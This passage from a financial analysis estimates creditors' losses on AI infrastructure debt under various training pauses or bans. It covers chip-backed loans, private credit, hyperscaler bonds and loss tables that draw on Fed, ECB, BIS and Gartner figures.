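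But if such a fund lost a quarter of its assets, its debt would rise to two dollars for each dollar of equity, which is generally the most American law allows when a business development company takes on new debt. Reaching that limit would not force it to sell its loans, but the banks that lend to it might have set stricter terms. Economists at the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own) note that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles that finance AI infrastructure, and they see refinancing pressure on those vehicles as one way that trouble could spread.

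A borrower could also default because its loan matures during a pause, even if its tenant keeps paying. Suppose the specimen loan matures six months into a one-year pause. The borrower has repaid $750 million and must refinance the other $5.25 billion. A new lender who expected the pause to end on schedule would value the chips at about $6.4 billion and lend 75% of that, or $4.8 billion. A lender who assumed that rents would stay low would lend only about $2 billion. In either case, the borrower would have to cover the shortfall or default.

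Loan terms could force a sale sooner. A lender that financed the chips through asset-backed securities might have to revalue them, and one that lent against a company's shares might demand more collateral as soon as the shares fell. If rating agencies downgraded the debt, insurers would have to hold more capital against it and might prefer to sell.

Rents might stay low after a pause ended, even if its end date were fixed in advance. After the US government lifted its drilling ban in 2010, activity in the Gulf took more than two years to return to its earlier level. If a one-year pause on training led to a second year of safety reviews and weak demand, the recovery rate on the specimen loan would fall from 100% to 82%. Lenders who feared several extensions might reasonably sell early, especially if they had no staff to run the cluster.

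### What the published estimates measure

None of the main published estimates measures creditors' losses from an AI pause. The closest is Hepp's, in the Chicago Booth article and the working paper behind it, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026). Hepp sorts AI debt by type and tests what would happen if investors became much less optimistic about the industry. The last column of the table describes how trouble would probably reach each type of debt.

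| Type of debt | Amount | Likely route to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520bn | Bond prices fall, but few companies default |
| Loans for projects and data centers | $250bn | The tenant weakens, or the borrower cannot refinance |
| Private credit | About $200bn, on Hepp's own estimate | Borrowers restructure and funds gradually mark down their loans |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn | Lenders revalue the collateral and advance less against it |
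| Specialist computing companies' loans against GPUs and other assets | $35bn | The tenant stops paying and the chips sell for too little |

These add up to about $1.07 trillion, not counting support from suppliers such as Nvidia, which Hepp considers impossible to measure reliably. In the stress test, AI-related shares lose $10–14 trillion and creditors lose $60–140 billion. Creditors lose only around 1% as much as shareholders because a company can keep paying its debts after its share price falls.

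The credit loss is a larger share of the debt that is actually at risk. If the hyperscalers kept paying, only the remaining $545 billion would be at risk, and a loss of $60–140 billion would be 11–26% of it.

Hepp's working paper also describes how the financing could break down. Long-term contracts for computing support the value of AI companies, which lets them borrow and build more. If investors begin to doubt the contracts, values fall, companies can borrow less and refinancing gets harder. A pause would give investors a strong reason to doubt the contracts. But Hepp tests a change in investors' beliefs, not a ban on training. A ban would also remove a major use for the chips, and the losses would depend on how long it lasted.

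The specimen loan gives a rough estimate of losses in a long pause. If half of the $545 billion defaulted and creditors recovered 45% of that, they would lose about $150 billion, slightly more than the top of Hepp's range. That is probably too high for a ban on training, because much of this debt is secured on buildings and power connections, which should hold their value better than chips. If the pause also stopped inference, creditors could lose much more, though no more than the $545 billion of principal on these loans.

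A private investor's 2026 model directly examines an industry-wide pause, but it measures losses to shareholders rather than creditors. In it, an international agency severely restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, partly offset by more inference as computing gets cheaper. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately drops by 27.8% and is still down 17.6% a year later. Frontier labs lose 69% of their value, chipmakers 56% and hyperscalers 34%. The investor concedes that some of the assumptions are fairly arbitrary. Changing how much the economy depends on AI, and how much AI depends on new training, gives an initial drop in the index of between 19% and 36%.

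In this model, the length of the pause hardly changes shareholders' losses. The index falls by 27.5% in a one-year pause and 29.6% in a four-year one, because shareholders have a claim on profits for decades to come and, under the model's assumptions, regulation keeps slowing AI progress after the pause ends. A chip lender has a claim on only a few years of rent, so lengthening the pause from one year to four cuts the specimen loan's recovery rate from 100% to 45%.

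The model's revenue forecast is fairly reassuring for lenders. AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause, to $911 billion, and grows by about a third in the second. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic's cash lasted about two and a half years on unchanged revenue. Shareholders could therefore suffer enormous losses well before many labs stopped paying rent. But a lab whose stock had fallen 69% would have to sell more than three times as many shares to raise the same amount, so its promises to pay for computing in later years would look much less reliable. The model doesn't include debts, defaults or resale prices, so it cannot be used to estimate creditors' losses.

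Gartner (2026) warns that companies may face impairments on over $3.5 trillion of their AI infrastructure spending before 2031. A company records an impairment when it lowers an asset's value in its accounts because the asset will earn less than expected. Gartner calculates that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion of revenue, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

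A write-down does not always cause a loss for lenders. If the owner of the chips behind the specimen loan wrote them down from $8 billion to $6 billion, its shareholders would lose their whole $2 billion stake, but the owner could still repay the full debt. The $4.9 trillion gap also includes the 12% return, which owners hope to earn but have not promised to anyone.

Gartner also assumes that companies will keep spending at their current pace, which they probably would not do in a pause. It forecasts investment of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. A long pause that began in early 2027 would make existing chips less valuable, but it could also stop companies from spending much of the $6 trillion.

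Creditors would suffer some of these losses even without a pause. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Some may find buyers and repay their debts, but others would presumably default. To measure what a pause would cost creditors, an analyst would have to subtract the losses they would suffer anyway.

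The European Central Bank (ECB) has tested a scenario with a similar disappointment in AI revenue. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that losses in this scenario spread through private credit and cost pension funds 5–6% of their total assets and insurers around 4%. These figures suggest who is exposed, but they are shares of all the institutions' assets, not of what AI companies owe them. The ECB (2026) warns that gaps in private credit data could lead to underestimates of direct exposures.

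### Counting each loss once

The largest figures for AI commitments are totals of contractual obligations, not estimates of possible credit losses. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees at seven large technology companies. The Fed cautions that these sums are "not directly comparable" with debt. Many of the payments are years away, and a guarantor may never have to pay.

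Adding guarantees and rent commitments to the debt would count some of the same money twice. In the June deal for Anthropic's chips, the SPV can borrow up to $34.5 billion, Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion, and Anthropic owes rent that should cover the debt. The noteholders can still lose at most $34.5 billion of principal. Whatever Broadcom pays under its guarantee reduces the noteholders' loss and becomes Broadcom's loss, so the total stays the same.

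The same problem arises when one lender borrows from another. Suppose a pension fund and a bank each put $3 billion into a credit fund, which uses the money to make the $6 billion specimen loan. Adding the pension fund's investment, the bank's loan and the specimen loan gives $12 billion, although the borrower received only $6 billion. The safest method is to start with the debt of the company that owns the chips or the site, then trace any loss to whoever bears it.

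The totals from Hepp and the Fed should not be added together either, because the Fed's estimate of more than $1.1 trillion in public debt for advanced computing probably includes most of Hepp's $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds.

Creditors can lose money by selling bonds after prices fall or by holding bonds that the borrower fails to repay. CoreWeave has unsecured bonds that pay 9.6% interest, and Furman reports that they now yield about 15%. If they have five years left, that yield implies a price of about 82 cents on the dollar. An investor who bought at full price and sold now would lose about 18%. One who kept the bonds would lose nothing if CoreWeave paid in full, but could lose much more than 18% if it defaulted.

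Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default costs about 12% of the insured amount a year. If investors expected to recover 40% after a default, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, they would lose 60%, and the price would imply roughly a 20% chance of default each year (12 ÷ 60). The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking the risk.

Share prices are even weaker evidence of what a pause would cost lenders. Technology stocks lost about $3 trillion in the crash of early November 2026, and some commentators blamed investors' fear of regulation after the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus disagree, pointing out that AI stocks had already fallen before the vote because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending. If they are right, the crash mostly didn't reflect what investors expected a pause to do.

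### Who would lose, and would they lose together?

In most deals, junior lenders would lose first. Suppose the specimen loan consisted of $4 billion of senior debt from banks and $2 billion of junior debt from a private-credit fund. If chip prices fell 39%, an immediate sale would repay the banks in full and return 20% of the fund's money. The banks would recover 67% after a 63% fall and 18% after a 90% fall, and the fund would recover nothing in either case.

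Hepp expects private-credit funds and vehicles that specialize in AI infrastructure to bear most of the permanent losses and pass them on to their investors, mainly pension plans and endowments. Hepp also expects insurers owned by private-equity firms to lose money, and banks and traditional insurers to lose less because they mostly hold senior debt. The Fed gives a similar list of investors in the riskier debt: high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles.

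The Fed puts the largest American banks' AI-related exposure at close to $1 trillion, including their lending to large technology companies, data-center developers, private-credit vehicles and electric utilities. Much of that lending is to borrowers that could easily survive a pause. Loans to funds that hold little except AI debt may be the most vulnerable.

Suppose such a fund has $10 billion of loans like the specimen loan and borrowed half of that money from a bank. If one lab stops and a tenth of the loans default, with the fund recovering 96% on those loans, its investors lose less than 1% of their money. If every loan defaults and the fund recovers 45%, it has $4.5 billion left and owes the bank $5 billion, so its investors lose everything and the bank loses 10%.

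A unilateral pause could also hurt several lenders at once if the lab had many suppliers. OpenAI's commitments include $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West's testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. The rating agency S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, The Stack reports. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's bondholders could lose money without ever having lent against OpenAI's chips. Oracle could limit the damage by renting the capacity to OpenAI's rivals.

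Diversification protects lenders much less in an industry-wide pause. Suppose an investor holds ten specimen loans to different tenants, each with a 10% chance of default and a 45% recovery rate. The expected loss is $3.3 billion whether or not the defaults are connected. The investor loses $33 billion if all ten loans default, and the chance of that is one in ten billion if the defaults are independent, but one in ten if a single event causes them all.

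Economists disagree about how far losses on this scale would spread. The BIS warned in June that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis (Constantin, 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*). Its concerns included companies that finance their own customers and poor disclosure of which assets borrowers have pledged. Furman thinks a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, because investors know that AI debt is risky and are charging for it, and because the funds that hold it have borrowed much less.

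Furman's argument is strong for an ordinary bust but weaker for a ban on training. Investors can be nervous about AI revenue without considering that a government might stop every tenant at once, and the buyers of the junior notes in Anthropic's chip deal seem to have charged little for that possibility. The risk is also growing. Capital spending used up 95% of the cash that the five biggest AI spenders generated over the past four quarters, compared with about half in 2024, and new borrowing now funds about a third of that spending.

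Losses would probably emerge slowly even if the pause began overnight. Hepp notes that private loans rarely trade and that funds update their valuations only periodically. Shares and public bonds would fall on the first day, while funds might take years to recognize that some loans would never be repaid. The delay makes a panic less likely, but pension plans could be relying on outdated values in the meantime.

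The final table shows the probability of default, the recovery rate and the expected loss on the example loan. The default probabilities are invented, and the expected losses exclude unpaid interest.

| Type of pause | Chance of default | Recovery rate | Expected loss | Who loses first | Do losses move together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab delays a run for six weeks | 5% | 100% | None | The borrower's owners | No |
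| One lab stops for a year | 20% | 96% | $48m | That lab's lenders and suppliers | Partly, through shared suppliers |
| All labs stop training for a year, and lenders can wait | 10% | 100% | None | The borrower's owners | Prices do, but most borrowers repay |
| All labs stop training for a year, and lenders must sell | 10% | 45% | $330m | Junior lenders, mainly private-credit funds | Strongly |
| All labs stop training for four years or more | 50% | 45% | $1.7bn | Junior lenders, then guarantors and senior lenders | Strongly |
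| Training and inference stop with no end in sight | 90% | 12% | $4.8bn | Nearly all creditors | Almost completely |

A waiting period for new models should cost lenders about as little as the six-week delay. A strict cap on capabilities R&D could affect them about as much as a ban on training, but a cap that left labs close to their current mix of work could have little effect.

A ban on new data centers does not fit in the table because it would mainly hurt lenders on unfinished sites. Suppose a lender has advanced $500 million for a half-built center, and the ban leaves the building worthless but the land and power connection worth $250 million. After selling costs of 10%, the lender would recover 45% of the loan, the same share as a chip lender who sold after prices fell 63%.
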